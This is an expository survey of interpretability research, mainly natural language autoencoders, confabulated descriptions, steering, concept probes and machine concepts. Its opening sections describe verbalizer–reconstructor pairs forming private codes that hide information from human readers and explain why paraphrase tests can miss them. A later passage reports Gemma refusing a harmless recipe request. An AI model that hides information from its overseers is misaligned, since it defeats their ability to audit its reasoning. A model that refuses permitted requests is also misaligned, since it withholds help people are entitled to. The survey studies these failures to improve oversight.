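A verbalizer and a reconstructor trained together might develop a private code, so that the text carries information a human reader can't see. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by altering the descriptions before reconstruction. Paraphrasing them, shuffling their points or translating them into French lowered FVE only a little, and the drop did not grow during training. These changes would have disrupted a code that depended on exact wording or order. Removing contradictory claims or cutting the text to two or three sentences lowered FVE much more, but those changes also remove information.

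A code could instead consist of false statements. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Hiskias Dingeto trained small NLAs on stories built from templates, so the true content was always known. In all five runs of standard training, the NLAs produced false wording that the reconstruction depended on. For example, a verbalizer might write "red mirror" whenever the story has a blue lamp. A paraphrase such as "crimson looking-glass" keeps the false meaning and might keep the code too.

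Dingeto exposed the codes by switching to a reconstructor that had not been trained with the verbalizer. The share of coded statements that affected the reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true statements kept their effect. The result shows that such codes can form, but because these were toy systems, it doesn't show that Anthropic's NLAs use them. It also means that a paraphrase test alone cannot rule out such codes.

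### How much of the prose is false?

Statements about the input text are easy to check, and many of them are false. Given a passage about Korean historical records, the NLA for Opus 4.6 named a specific chronicle, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that the passage did not mention. Its confabulations tend to get the theme right but the details wrong. About 64% of its claims about themes were true, compared with 28% of those about named people, places or works and 24% of those about finer details.

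The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat through training, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take as a sign that reinforcement learning doesn't directly encourage confabulation. But Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) later repeated the training on three smaller open models in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* and found more confabulation. The share of claims that the text did not support, and the share of each description made up of such claims, rose by up to 11 percentage points.

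They also tested the NLAs Anthropic had released for four open models. A judge model was given only an NLA's description and had to pick the true continuation of the text from ten candidates. Another judge compared each claim in the description with the text.

| Model explained | Correct continuation chosen | Claims not supported by the text |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 98.0% | 92.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 96.6% | 83.1% |
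| Gemma-3-27B | 98.2% | 76.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 99.0% | 76.4% |

The last column includes claims that the text neither supports nor contradicts, so not all of them are false. A description can still be very useful for identifying its source text even when most of its claims lack support. One source text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description correctly said that the passage was about someone's real name, but gave three different wrong names. That would be enough to pick the right continuation out of ten, but it would badly mislead anyone who wanted the name.

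### Starting from false descriptions

The verbalizer learns to write from Claude's guesses, so its descriptions may reflect Claude more than the activation. One team tested this by retraining an NLA for Qwen2.5-7B after each change to the guesses.

The researchers first added the same sentence to every description: "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." After the warm start, the verbalizer reliably repeated it. Reinforcement learning removed it completely in fewer than 100 of about 780 steps. Descriptions are limited to 150 tokens, and a fixed sentence uses some of them without giving any information about the activation.

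Next, the researchers had Claude weave a love of Carthage into its descriptions. After 100 training steps, 9% of the verbalizer's descriptions mentioned Carthage, and after 200 steps, 0.6% did. At the end of training, two in 1,000 still mentioned it. Neither expressed affection, and one was about Carthage College. Training can therefore remove a bias that doesn't help reconstruction.

Then they told Claude to make every statement false.

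| | Normal start | False start |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE at the end | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims at the end | 7.6% | 0.7% |

"Plausible" here means true of the text, as judged by Claude Opus 4.8. Measured by FVE, the two finished NLAs reconstruct activations almost equally well. Yet 99.3% of the claims from the NLA with the false start are implausible, and the one with the normal start produces about eleven times as many plausible claims. Training also made the normal NLA less truthful, in line with what Lek and colleagues found.

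The false start still contained some accurate information, however, because Claude nearly always quoted the last words of the snippet correctly, even when told to lie. Those words may matter most for reconstruction. Earlier tests had found that deleting the final paragraph of a description, which usually concerns the last token, ruined the reconstruction, while deleting the others had little effect. When the team trained an NLA on final paragraphs alone, it reached an FVE of 0.67. Which part of a description matters most may depend on the kind of text. *NLA thought anchors*, which examines whether descriptions contain the answer a model is about to give, reports that the first sentence matters most for reconstruction.

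Claude's false statements may help too. They still tended to relate to the subject, and a reconstructor could learn which kinds of falsehood go with which kinds of text.

These results come from one small, fairly old model and a fifth of the documents that Anthropic used. Explanations from the NLA for Opus 4.6 contain far more true claims than any of these, so a larger model may help a lot. But its FVE is lower, at about 0.61, which is further evidence that explanations do not become more truthful as reconstruction improves.

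### Mathematics without written reasoning

One use for prose descriptions is to reveal reasoning that a model does not write down. Another team tried this by asking open models to answer about 900 competition problems immediately and running the released NLAs on the last activation before each answer. Gemma-3-27B got 15% of the problems right and Llama-3.3-70B got 18%, so the team focused on the 123 easiest, of which each model solved 45.

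Some of the results look impressive. On a problem asking for the slope of the line through (6, 9) and (−1, −5), the description of Gemma's activation included the slope formula, the intermediate value 14/7 and the answer, 2. Most descriptions were less coherent. They often mentioned the answer the model was about to give, but among other numbers, so a reader couldn't tell which one it would choose.

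The descriptions were worst at explaining mistakes. Of Gemma's 763 wrong answers, about 3% had a description that gave even an ambiguous hint of what had gone wrong, and only two had a description that gave a reasonably clear one. In one of those two cases, Gemma was asked for the smallest *n* for which 2ⁿ + 1 and 2ⁿ − 1 are both composite, and it answered 561 instead of 6. The description mentioned Carmichael numbers, a kind of composite number that passes a common test for primes, and 561 is the smallest of them. When the team changed the description to mention powers of two with composite neighbours, and steered Gemma with the difference between the reconstructions from the original and edited descriptions, Gemma answered 6.

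This is not strong evidence, because among 65 similar problems, a steering direction taken from an unrelated problem corrected the answer in 10 cases, while the problem's own direction corrected it in 11. Steering in almost any direction may be enough to change some wrong answers. Claude Opus 4.7 also guessed the Carmichael mistake from the question and answer alone, so a verbalizer could have guessed it too.

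A smaller experiment on multiplication distinguishes somewhat better between reading the network's internal state and guessing. When Qwen2.5-7B was about to write a wrong digit, the verbalizer's description hinted at that digit in 88 of 137 cases and at the correct digit in only one. If the verbalizer had solved the multiplication correctly on its own, it would have named the correct digit. But because it is a copy of Qwen, it might have made the same mistake independently.

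The verbalizer may also do part of the arithmetic. Across the multiplications, the descriptions pointed to Qwen's digit 90.5% of the time, while a linear probe on the same layer found it only 50.8% of the time. The digit may be stored in a way that a linear probe can't read, or the verbalizer may be finishing a calculation that Qwen had only begun. Editing the digit in the description rarely changed Qwen's output, but this is weak evidence against the description, because tests on the network showed that the answer takes effect a few layers later.

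### Identifying a state without explaining it

Kristina Šekrst and Barbara Geld argued in October 2026 that these failures follow from what an NLA's score measures. Their example in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* is a description with two clauses. One clause links the state to apologetic words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the other adds that the model is choosing to break bad news gently. The argument runs like this:

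1. The clause about "sorry" and "unfortunately" identifies the state, while the clause about breaking bad news gently characterises it by saying what it does.
2. To rebuild an activation, the reconstructor only has to know which activation it is. The identifying clause may be enough.
3. If the characterising clause does affect the reconstruction, it earns credit for moving the result closer to the target, not for being true. A false clause that moves it equally close earns the same credit.
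4. A good reconstruction therefore shows that the description contains enough information to find the activation. It doesn't show that what the description says about the activation's role is true.
5. Characterising clauses need a separate test. For hidden goals or a private suspicion of being tested, which people most want to detect, a production model offers no known truth to test them against.

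Steps 1 to 4 seem right, and the false-start experiment nearly demonstrates them. Step 5 is more open to dispute, because researchers can sometimes test a claim about a hidden state by its effects. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues already treat descriptions as hypotheses. When an early version of Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian, the descriptions suggested that the model represented the user as a Russian speaker, and the researchers later found faulty training examples that explained this.

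Šekrst and Geld's complaint is partly about publicity. *Natural Language Autoencoders*, Anthropic's announcement for a general audience, introduced "a method for understanding activations that does speak for itself". A regulator who had read only the announcement might mistake a description of a network's activations for the network's own testimony.

### Changing the description to change the model

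The best evidence in favour of NLAs comes from interventions. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Opus 4.6 continues with a line that ends in "rabbit". The description at the line break already mentions rabbits. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", reconstructed an activation from each version, and took the difference Δ. They then added it to the model's real activation at that one token:

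*h* → *h* + α‖*h*‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖

where α sets the strength. At a high enough strength, the rhyme on "rabbit" disappeared and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The steering succeeded about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd, such as one that ended "a mouse in a house of a cat".

Another experiment avoids the objection that the edit just made the word "mouse" more likely. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and the model almost always gave an even number. When they changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steered with the difference, odd answers became much more common, although the edit did not mention a number. A random direction had less effect. The original behaviour was fragile, however, and did not appear in the public version of the model.

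Šekrst and Geld accept that the edited words matter, but note that adding Δ may work like adding "even numbers are penalised" to the prompt. The model's response would then show that the state influences the choice, but not whether the state is a belief, a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards certain outputs. They also note that this evidence came from the steering, not the reconstruction score. Both points are fair, but for many purposes it is enough to know that a state about rewards affects the answer, whatever one calls that state. The main limit is that each intervention supports only the claim it tests.

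### Repeated claims and deleted claims

Most claims are never tested by intervention, but readers can use repetition as an easier sign of whether a claim is true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of a text and found that claims which recurred at several tokens were more likely to be true. They recommend trusting recurring themes more than isolated details. But the same verbalizer produces all ten descriptions, so a systematic error can recur too. The test also covered only claims about the text, and nobody has shown that the same pattern holds for claims about a model's motives.

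Deleting claims one at a time tests more directly what the reconstruction uses. Removing true claims increased the error more than removing false ones, and removing false claims related to the text increased it more than removing unrelated false ones. The pattern was too noisy to judge individual claims. Šekrst and Geld argue that the pattern reflects closeness rather than truth, because a false claim would not score higher on a measure of truth for being on the right subject. The deletions involved only claims about the text, so they did not test characterising clauses.

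Dingeto's version of the test replaced each specific claim with a false one instead of deleting it. In the released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, this clearly affected the reconstruction for only about 2% of 1,517 claims. The true share is probably higher, because a similar test detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. Paraphrasing did little harm to the reconstruction, but hiding the content words made it fail, which suggests that the score depends mostly on the general subject.

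The descriptions do follow the activation at that general level. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) added and subtracted activations for single words, as in "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives "queen". The verbalizer's descriptions of the results named the expected word in 80% to 87% of cases and almost never named the subtracted word. No input text corresponds to such a combination, so the verbalizer could not have succeeded by recovering the input. This is good evidence that descriptions identify what is in an activation.

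*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether descriptions of a network's internal state help explain mistakes that models make in ordinary use. For example, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function called randomNum in 26 of 30 attempts. After the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it did so only once in 30. Claude Opus 4.8 had to predict whether edits like this would change a model's behaviour. It did no better with descriptions from an NLA than with the conversation alone, and oracles and sparse autoencoders didn't help either.

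The descriptions usually mentioned both what the edit changed and the behaviour, but they stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that had an effect. This is a demanding test because the conversation already reveals a lot. Some descriptions did help, but others misled Opus about as much. The result still fits Šekrst and Geld's distinction well, since the descriptions identified the relevant concepts but left out how they were connected.

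### A reward for ruling things out

If the reward is part of the problem, changing it may help. Lek and colleagues point out that the usual reward can fail to give credit for true and useful information. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point right, left, up or down, and a description correctly states that it is horizontal. This rules out two of the four possibilities, but right and left cancel out, so the reconstructor's best single guess is no better than before. If it guesses "right", the squared error is equally likely to be 0 or 4, an average of 2. Without the description, the same guess has equally likely errors of 0, 4, 2 and 2, which also average 2.

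Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the description, and scores how well it removes the noise. If the noisy copy lies halfway between right and up, the description "horizontal" is enough to identify the original as right, so it earns a reward.

| Model explained | Unsupported claims, usual reward | Unsupported claims, Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|
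| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% | 71.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.8% | 60.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81.3% | 72.8% |

The descriptions were better written and remained about as useful for predicting the text and the model's behaviour. But most of their claims were still unsupported, and this reward does not directly measure whether claims are true either.

Another option is to replace free prose with a ranked list of phrases, each with its own score, so that a reader can test every item. Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, have the model propose phrases such as "black hole", derive a direction for each one, and compare it with the activation. On 2,400 prompts that required an unstated intermediate concept, the right phrase was among the top ten results 36.6% or 54.5% of the time, depending on the tool that supplied the first clues. Swapping one concept's direction for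 another's shifted the model's answers as expected.

### Training the model so that explanations can be checked

Dingeto concludes that improving the reader is not enough. When he rewarded a verbalizer for claims that affect the reconstruction, it restructured its sentences in ways that raised the score, but the claims were no better grounded. When he trained a model to bring its activations closer to their reconstructions, the model lost information that a probe had been able to read.

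He therefore proposed in July 2026 to train the model itself. His method, RECAP, starts with a choice of content that should stay readable, such as whether certain words have appeared in the text. During training, simple linear predictors try to read this content from the model's activations, and their errors count against the model:

loss = (error in predicting the next token) + *w* × (error of the linear predictors)

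The weight *w* sets how much readability matters. Afterwards, an auditor trains a new probe, independent of those predictors, and uses it to check what a verbalizer writes about the chosen content.

RECAP worked almost perfectly on the template stories. New NLAs described the chosen content correctly nearly 100% of the time, the private codes did not appear, and the model's prediction error rose by only 0.001. Results were more mixed on Pythia-160M, a real but very small language model. With 64 chosen words, new probes reached an AUROC of at least 0.95, compared with 0.77 to 0.80 for a model without RECAP. Prediction error rose by about 0.01, meaning the model gave the correct token about 1% less probability. With 512 words, the error rose by 0.14 to 0.20, or 13% to 18% less probability for the correct token.

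A new verbalizer described the chosen content correctly only 44% to 46% of the time, up from nearly zero without RECAP. The probe was better at detecting the verbalizer's errors, and ranked true claims above false ones with an AUROC of 0.96. Dingeto then edited false descriptions to maximize their reconstruction score. The edits removed about 87% of the score's penalty for falsehood, but the probe still detected the false descriptions with an AUROC of 0.95. For the model without RECAP, the probe's AUROC fell to 0.51, which is no better than chance.

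RECAP thus makes some of the prose checkable by returning to concept probes, and it shares their main limitation, which is that someone must choose the content in advance and have reliable labels for it. Both are easy for words in a text, but labels for an intention to deceive are as uncertain as they were for the deception probes. Free prose is attractive because it can make surprising claims, and these are the claims that people are least likely to have chosen to check in advance.

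## Do networks use concepts for which people have no words?

Concept probes, feature labels and NLAs all use existing words. If a network uses a concept that has no name, these methods can describe it only with the nearest familiar words, which may be badly wrong.

A concept can lack a name for several reasons, and the reason determines what an explanation would need.

| Case | Example | What an explanation would need |
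|---|---|---|
| People have the concept but no word for it | Russian has separate basic words for lighter and darker blue; English speakers see the difference but call both "blue" | A longer phrase or a new word |
| People lack the concept but could learn it | A pattern that a chess program uses and grandmasters have not noticed | Examples and practice |
| People could not grasp the concept | No confirmed example | Perhaps only measurements of where it occurs and what it does |

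The boldest claims about "alien" concepts in networks concern the last row, but nearly all the evidence concerns the other two.

### New words for machine concepts

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that people and machines divide up the world differently, even where they seem to agree. A network may have a neuron that tracks something like sentiment, but calling it "sentiment" encourages researchers to overlook how it differs from the human idea. They would give it a new word, such as "sentiment_M", to remind researchers that they still have to find out what it means.

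New words are also convenient. Without the word "house", we would need a long description each time, and we couldn't use that description to build words like "houseboat" or "courthouse". A useful word is general enough to reuse and specific enough to be informative. A word for the exact position of the chairs around one table would be too specific to reuse often, and Hewitt and colleagues think exact accounts of a network's workings have the same problem.

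They accept that existing words may be able to describe any concept, even if only at length. Their argument therefore shows only that ordinary vocabulary may lack short names for what networks do, which is a weaker claim than the one in their title, so most of their case belongs in the first two rows of the table.

Their method for teaching a model a new word works like this:

1. Add a token to the model's vocabulary. Like every other token, it has an embedding, the list of numbers that represents it when it enters the network.
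2. Collect prompts that contain the new token, each with a better reply and a worse one.
3. Adjust the embedding *E* to minimise the average of *L*(prompt, better reply, worse reply), where the loss *L* is lower when the model favours the better reply. Leave all the other weights alone.

Since nothing else changes, the model behaves exactly as before whenever the new token is absent.

In one test, the new token replaced "ensure" in requests such as "ensure that the response is between 400 and 600 words". Google's Gemma model never met the length limits with "ensure" but met them much more often with the new token. Another token stood for variety. For its training data, a stronger model wrote a series of different replies to each request, and the next reply in the series was always treated as better than a repeat of the previous one.

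Hewitt and colleagues tested this token with a game in which a model guesses a number from 1 to 9. Random guessing finds the number within 10 tries 69% of the time. Gemma nearly always guessed 5 or 7, so its chance of success was only about 20% even after 100 tries, close to the 2 in 9 chance that the number is one of those two. With the new token, its guesses varied much more and its chance of success rose sharply.

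Both tokens stand for concepts that people already have, so these results show better control of a model rather than the discovery of new concepts. A third experiment started instead from Gemma's scores of its own replies. The researchers trained a token on the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring replies, so that it stood for whatever Gemma rates as good. When asked for an "extremely good" answer, with the new token in place of "good", Gemma scored its replies 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 when asked for an "extremely not good" answer.

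The gap is small, but the replies were informative. Asked for a tiramisu recipe that was "extremely not good" in this sense, Gemma refused, saying it could not provide unsafe recipes. The replies Gemma scored lowest were often refusals. The token has no definition, so the researchers learned this by reading the replies it produced.

Researchers can also ask the model for a definition. *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025) describes a token trained to produce incorrect answers. Its embedding started as a copy of the one for "single", but when the researchers asked the model to describe replies of this kind, it called them incorrect. Not every question produced a useful description of every token, so they asked many questions and had another model, Gemini, summarise the answers. Such a description could be a confabulation, but researchers can easily check it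 by putting it in a prompt in place of the token and seeing whether the model behaves the same way.

### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

Games offer a better chance of finding concepts that people lack, because programs now play them better than any person. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess only by playing against itself. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched AlphaZero's internals for ideas that human players had missed.

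They treated a concept as a direction *v* in AlphaZero's activations. To find one, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred in a position with a worse line that it had considered. They then looked for the simplest direction that always scored the preferred line at least as high:

minimise the sum of |*v*ᵢ|, subject to *v* · *h*_preferred ≥ *v* · *h*_worse for every pair

Minimising this sum sets most entries in *v* to zero, so the concept involves few neurons. The calculation uses no human labels.

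Most directions found this way are useless to a person, so Schut and colleagues filtered them twice. To test whether a concept was teachable, they trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated it and checked whether its play improved on new positions of the same kind. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. To test for novelty, they checked whether patterns from AlphaZero's own games could reconstruct the direction better than patterns from human games. This removed 27.1% of the rest, leaving less than 2% of the original candidates.

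Four grandmasters, who had each won a world championship title, then worked through 36 to 48 puzzles each. They first solved some puzzles unaided, then studied others with AlphaZero's analysis, and finally solved new puzzles that used the same concepts. All four chose AlphaZero's move more often at the end than at the start, with gains of 6 to 42 percentage points.

These gains amount to only a few puzzles. Split evenly over three stages, 36 to 48 puzzles come to 12 to 16 per stage, so a gain of 6 points is one more correct puzzle and 42 points is about five. The study describes no control group of players who practised without AlphaZero's analysis, so some of the improvement may have come from warming up, easier puzzles in the last stage, or a general feel for AlphaZero's style. Schut and colleagues also describe a case in which the learning failed.

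Even so, this is the best evidence that a network can hold a concept that experts lack but can learn. The grandmasters learned it from examples, without a name or a definition. Choosing the same moves as AlphaZero does not prove that they had acquired the same concept, though the difference may not matter to a chess player. The study provides no evidence about concepts beyond human reach, because its teachability filter discarded the candidates that even a weaker copy of AlphaZero could not learn.

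### More properties than descriptions

Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Xeno-Interpretability*, are interested in the concepts that such a filter might throw away. They define a xeno-representation as a distinction that a model represents and uses but that has no adequate counterpart among human concepts. To show that there is room for such things, they count:

1. A property of a network's state is a yes-or-no distinction, so one can identify it with the set of states that have it.
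2. A description is a finite string of symbols, whether in English, mathematics or computer code. One could list all such strings in order, so there are no more of them than there are whole numbers.
3. If the network has infinitely many possible states, Cantor's theorem implies that there are more sets of states than whole numbers.
4. Some properties therefore have no finite description.

Real networks store numbers with limited precision, so they have a finite number of states, *N*, and 2^*N* properties, one for each set of states. Any property can therefore be described by listing the states that have it, but the list is usually far too long to use. Two neurons that can each take four values have 16 joint states and 65,536 properties, so it takes 16 binary digits to pick out one property. If 1,000 neurons each store 16 binary digits, they have 2^16,000 joint states, and picking out a typical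 property would take about 2^16,000 binary digits, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

The counting is correct, but it does not show which properties a network uses. The same counting applies to a thermostat that stores the temperature as a 16-digit binary number. It has 65,536 possible states, and most properties of those states have no description much shorter than a list of 65,536 yes-or-no answers, but the thermostat uses only one property, whether the temperature is below the setting.

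A network can't use a property that has no finite description. For example, a neuron in a later layer that fires when *w* · *h* + *b* is above zero divides activations *h* into two sets, and *w* and *b* describe that division completely. More generally, a network's weights are a finite description of every distinction it computes, and Pierucci and colleagues count mathematics and code as descriptions. Such a description may be much too long to understand, which is the familiar difficulty of reading weights.

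Pierucci and colleagues accept most of this. They call the great majority of these properties arbitrary cuts or noise, and say that only experiments can show whether trained models use any that people cannot interpret.

### Locating a representation and interpreting it

More usefully, they separate two tasks that researchers often treat as one. Designating a representation means identifying it, by giving its coordinates or a procedure that finds it. Interpreting it means saying in human terms what it distinguishes. A researcher could know where a representation is, when it is active and what happens when it is removed, and still not know what it means.

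They imagine a feature that fires on a deceptive promise in a conversation, a deceptive cadence in music, an exception that changes the meaning of a legal rule, and a late branch that changes the result of a computer program. "An expectation that turns out wrong" covers all four, but the model may be using something more specific. The example is useful partly because it is borderline. The phrase captures some of the feature, and, as with labels for ordinary features, a longer description might be adequate even if a few words are not. Nobody has said how much of the feature a human concept must capture to be "adequate".

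Pierucci and colleagues propose a search along these lines:

1. Look for structure in the activations that recurs across many prompts and datasets, without deciding in advance what it should mean.
2. Choose an outcome to measure, then change the structure on new data and compare the effect with that of random changes of the same size.
3. Try several methods of describing the structure. It becomes a candidate if its location and effects stay stable while the descriptions fail or disagree.

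The outcome can be unfamiliar, such as a rise in the chance that the first and fifteenth words of a reply both contain the letter "a". They suggest weighing the evidence with a Bayes factor, which is the probability of the data if the structure has an effect of its own, divided by the probability of the data if any disturbance would have had the same effect. A value above 1 favours a specific effect.

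The last step is the weakest, because a failed description may only mean that nobody has thought of the right one yet. For example, networks that multiply looked hopelessly messy until someone put the numbers in a different order.

The chess study suggests a stronger test. Researchers could show people many texts in which the structure is active and many in which it is not, then ask them to predict its activity in new texts. If people learn to do this, they can grasp the concept even if none of them can define it. If they fail after long practice while a second, separately trained network learns quickly from the same examples, that would be evidence for a concept people cannot grasp, although a better teacher might still manage to teach it to them. Pierucci and colleagues offer a research programme but do not report a confirmed case.

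### What a model can put into words

A different way to divide up a network's activity is to ask which parts of it the model itself can report. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, do this for Anthropic's Claude models with a tool they call the Jacobian lens. It measures how a small change to an activation *h* in a middle layer would change the model's final activation, at the same token and at later ones. Averaging this over 1,000 varied prompts gives one table of numbers for each layer:

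*J* = average of ∂*h*_final / ∂*h*

Multiplying an activation by *J* estimates the effect it tends to have on the model's output. The model's usual last step then converts the result into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens are words that the activation makes the model more likely to say, now or later. When the prompt is "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model answered 6 instead of 8.

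Each token has its own direction at each layer. The researchers use the term "J-space" for the activations that one can build by adding up a few of these directions, usually no more than 25, which is about how many are active at once. J-space accounts for at most 10% of the variance in the model's activations.

That small part has a disproportionately large effect. In one test, the model selected an item in a category, such as a sport, and then named it. In another, it answered questions with an unstated middle step, like the one about the spider. The researchers built a direction for each concept without using the lens, split it into the parts inside and outside J-space, and swapped one part at a time for the matching part of another concept's direction.

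| Test | Part swapped | Share of the direction's variance | Swap succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming an item | Inside J-space | 6–7% | 59% |
| Naming an item | Outside J-space | About 93% | 5% |
| Unstated middle step | Inside J-space | Roughly 10–15% | 61% |
| Unstated middle step | Outside J-space | Roughly 85–90% | 28% |

A swap in the naming test succeeded if the new item rose into the model's five most likely answers. A swap in the test of unstated steps succeeded if the new answer ranked first. When the researchers also stopped the concept from re-entering J-space in later layers, the success rate fell from 5% to zero in the naming test and from 28% to 6% in the other. The naming result is partly built into the method, because the lens selects directions by their effect on the model's output. The result for unstated steps is more informative, because nothing in the method required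 the model to reason with the same directions it uses to produce words.

Gurnee and colleagues compared J-space with the features of a sparse autoencoder and found that at most about 15% of the features lined up with it. The rest mostly involved syntax and bookkeeping. One fired on the first digit of a page range in an academic citation, and another on section headings in academic papers. Anyone can describe these features, so the measurements do not support the conclusion that 90% of a model's activity consists of things nobody has words for.

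Line breaking is another example. While a model continues a text with lines of fixed width, the number of characters in the line does not appear in J-space, and swapping number directions there does not move the line breaks. When the same model is asked how long the line is, the number does appear in J-space, and a swap changes the answer from 46 to 65. "The number of characters in the line" is an ordinary concept in both cases. J-space shows what a model is ready to report or reason with at a given moment, and much of what lies outside it has a plain English name.

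The lens can also miss concepts that the model uses in its reasoning. It has one direction per token, so it shows "photosynthesis" only as the fragment "phot", and a concept with no name would be harder still to spot. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* similarly distinguishes J-space from the model's real working space, which J-space only approximates. At some positions the top words make no sense to the researchers, who do not know whether they are seeing noise, a concept that needs several tokens, or real content they don't recognise.

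### Do networks and people arrive at the same concepts?

There are serious reasons to expect networks to use few concepts that are alien to people. Language models learn mostly from text that people wrote, so human categories are among the most useful patterns for them to learn. Also, according to the Platonic representation hypothesis, which Pierucci and colleagues attribute to Huh and co-workers, networks tend towards a shared statistical representation of reality as they become more capable, even when they learn from different kinds of data. If that representation reflects the world, people may share much of it.

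AlphaZero provides some of the best evidence that networks can learn human concepts without copying them, because it trained without human games. The Decoder, a technology news site, describes a study by McGrath and co-workers that found human chess concepts in AlphaZero's activations. AlphaZero learned the value of the pieces first, and then much of basic opening play within a short stretch of training. It could not have copied these ideas from people, so they must come from the game itself.

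The strong form of the hypothesis has held up less well. Pierucci and colleagues cite work by Gröger and co-workers, who corrected the usual similarity measures for model size and found much weaker evidence that whole representations converge. The evidence that concepts have similar close neighbours in different networks held up, so two networks may both place "cat" near "dog" but differ in how they arrange concepts overall.

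Convergence between networks would not settle whether they use concepts for which people have no words, since two networks could both arrive at a distinction that no person can follow. Hewitt and colleagues add that convergence with people may reverse as systems surpass human ability. A weak chess program gets closer to human play as it improves, but one already stronger than any grandmaster may move further away.

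In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a transformer with 270 million parameters that plays chess at grandmaster level. They could read human concepts, such as control of the centre, from its early layers with up to 85% accuracy, but from its deeper layers with only 50% to 65%. They describe the deeper layers as drifting towards alien representations. However, the drop in accuracy does not show what the deeper layers represent instead. Those layers may simply be computing which move to make and no longer keep the earlier information in an easily readable form, much as the last layers of a language model focus on predicting the next word.

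### Looking where the words are

Pierucci and colleagues suspect that networks seem familiar mainly because of how researchers examine them. Concept probes and *Network Dissection* can find only concepts that someone chose beforehand, and the Jacobian lens can give results only as tokens. We can learn little about how much such methods miss by counting their successes.

This objection is fair, but it applies less to methods that don't begin with a concept. A sparse autoencoder learns its features before anyone names them, and the recent claim that most neurons are readable came from describing neurons that researchers had not selected for a known meaning. If networks relied mainly on concepts people have no words for, such methods should find many strong, stable effects that people can't describe.

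Many features defy description, including almost half of the Gemma 2 9B features examined, in which experts found no coherent pattern. Some of these might stand for concepts without names. Others are probably accidents of training, since many features change from one run to the next and some have little effect on the model. Telling them apart would require the stability and intervention tests that Pierucci and colleagues propose. Researchers have had little reason to run these tests, because they usually judge a dictionary by how many of its features they can label. A stable, influential feature that nobody can label therefore counts against the dictionary, even though a search for nameless concepts should keep it.

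## Must a familiar explanation be less accurate?

Even if every concept in a network had a familiar name, an explanation built from those names might still have to be wrong somewhere. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives the best-known argument for this. It has four steps, the third of them implicit:

1. An explanation that matched a model completely would equal the model.
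2. Nobody would then need the original model, because the explanation could replace it.
3. People want explanations of models that are too complicated to understand, so a useful explanation has to be simpler than the model.
4. A useful explanation therefore can't match the model completely, and must be wrong for some inputs.

Rudin is writing about explanations that are themselves models, such as simple rules that imitate a complicated program's outputs. Rules that agree with the program 90% of the time are wrong the other 10%, and a user can't tell which explanations to trust.

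Rudin therefore recommends using simple models from the start for decisions such as bail. These models need not be less accurate. COMPAS, a commercial program that uses more than 130 factors to predict whether someone will be arrested again, is no more accurate than three rules based on age and past crimes. Most of this evidence comes from tables whose columns have a clear meaning, though, and nobody has a similarly simple language model.

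### Equal in what respect?

The first step is open to doubt, because two descriptions can give the same outputs even when one is far easier to read. "Add the numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 113" fits on one line and almost always predicts the modular addition network's answer, while the network's weights would fill a book. Rudin allows for this, and would say that such a model was interpretable all along. The argument then applies only to models that have no short exact description, and it can be hard to tell which those are, as it was with the networks that multiply.

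An explanation can also be incomplete without being wrong. Rudin's explanations have to predict the output for every input, so anything they leave out shows up as an error. But a sentence like "the customer wants a refund" in the shop example can leave out nearly everything and still be true. Compact proofs even turn a partial explanation into a true guarantee about the whole network.

Rudin also objects that an explanation can predict a model's outputs well and still describe the wrong computation. Suppose a model predicts arrests from age and criminal record, both of which correlate with race. The explanation "because this person is black" might match most of the model's outputs, although the model never uses race. Simplicity doesn't cause this error, since the correct explanation, "because of age and criminal record", is just as short and familiar.

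Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues define a perfect match more exactly in *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025). They compare the answer a user works out from the model's input, translated into the user's terms, with the model's own output, translated the same way. The model is fully interpretable to that user if the two answers agree for every input, and partly interpretable if they agree for only some.

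By this definition, any function is interpretable in principle, given the right translation and a capable enough user, but this is hard to check because there can be so many possible inputs. For example, 100 black or white pixels can form about 10³⁰ different images. Barbiero and colleagues prove that a shorter check requires a smaller set of concepts that keeps all the information relevant to the answer, and a translation that preserves what the concepts mean. Familiar words can therefore give an exact explanation if they cover everything that matters to the answer.

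### Falsehoods that do no harm

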